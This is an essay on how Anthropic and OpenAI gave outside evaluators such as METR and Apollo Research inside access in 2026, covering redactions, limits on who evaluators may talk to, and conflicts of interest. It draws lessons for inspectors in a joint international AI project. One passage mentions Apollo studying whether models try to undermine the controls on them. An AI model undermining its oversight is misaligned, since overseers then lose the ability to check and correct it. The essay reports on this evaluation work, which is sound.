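In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same at his company, with "employee-like access". The evaluators don't represent governments, but much like partner nationals in a joint AI project, they are supposed to see what insiders see and tell people outside.

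Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, and METR could publicly object to these without revealing what had been removed.

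The evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withheld the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it would consider sharing them where the stakes justified it. METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects could not see the embedded team's work. A joint project could separate a partner's inspectors from that partner's own AI developers in the same way, though a government could ignore the separation more easily than a nonprofit could.

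METR published its first results on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the pledge. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was therefore able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for its host.

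METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason for a company with competitors, but in a joint project every partner may have AI developers at home, so the host could use the same reason to redact almost anything. An inspector could then warn her government that something was wrong but not explain what it was. A panel drawn from several members, not the host alone, should decide what she has to leave out.

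OpenAI gave its evaluators less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The materials available to them include source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but each gets only what its assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

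Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that standards for this kind of work do not yet exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

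According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said these arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support much of their complaint. OpenAI's programme is useful, but it provides much less access than Altman promised.

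The limits on conversation would be especially damaging in a joint project, because a technician who knew about a secret copy might not be on the approved list. Short visits are also a weakness, since a host could wait until the evaluators had gone. Partner nationals on the permanent staff would be harder to avoid. They would hear colleagues complain, and notice when someone moved to a team that nobody would discuss.

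The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. An evaluator who hopes for more contracts has much the same reason to be cautious as a secondee who hopes for a promotion at home.

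In a recent pilot with Google, an evaluator could test a model without letting Google see the test questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A partner in a joint project could use this method to check whether a model contained too much information about the partner's nuclear weapons, without showing the host what the partner was worried about.

The September pledges are voluntary. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits, but the developers will hire the auditors themselves. The founders of a joint project could instead let each member appoint its own inspectors, whom the host could neither choose nor dismiss.
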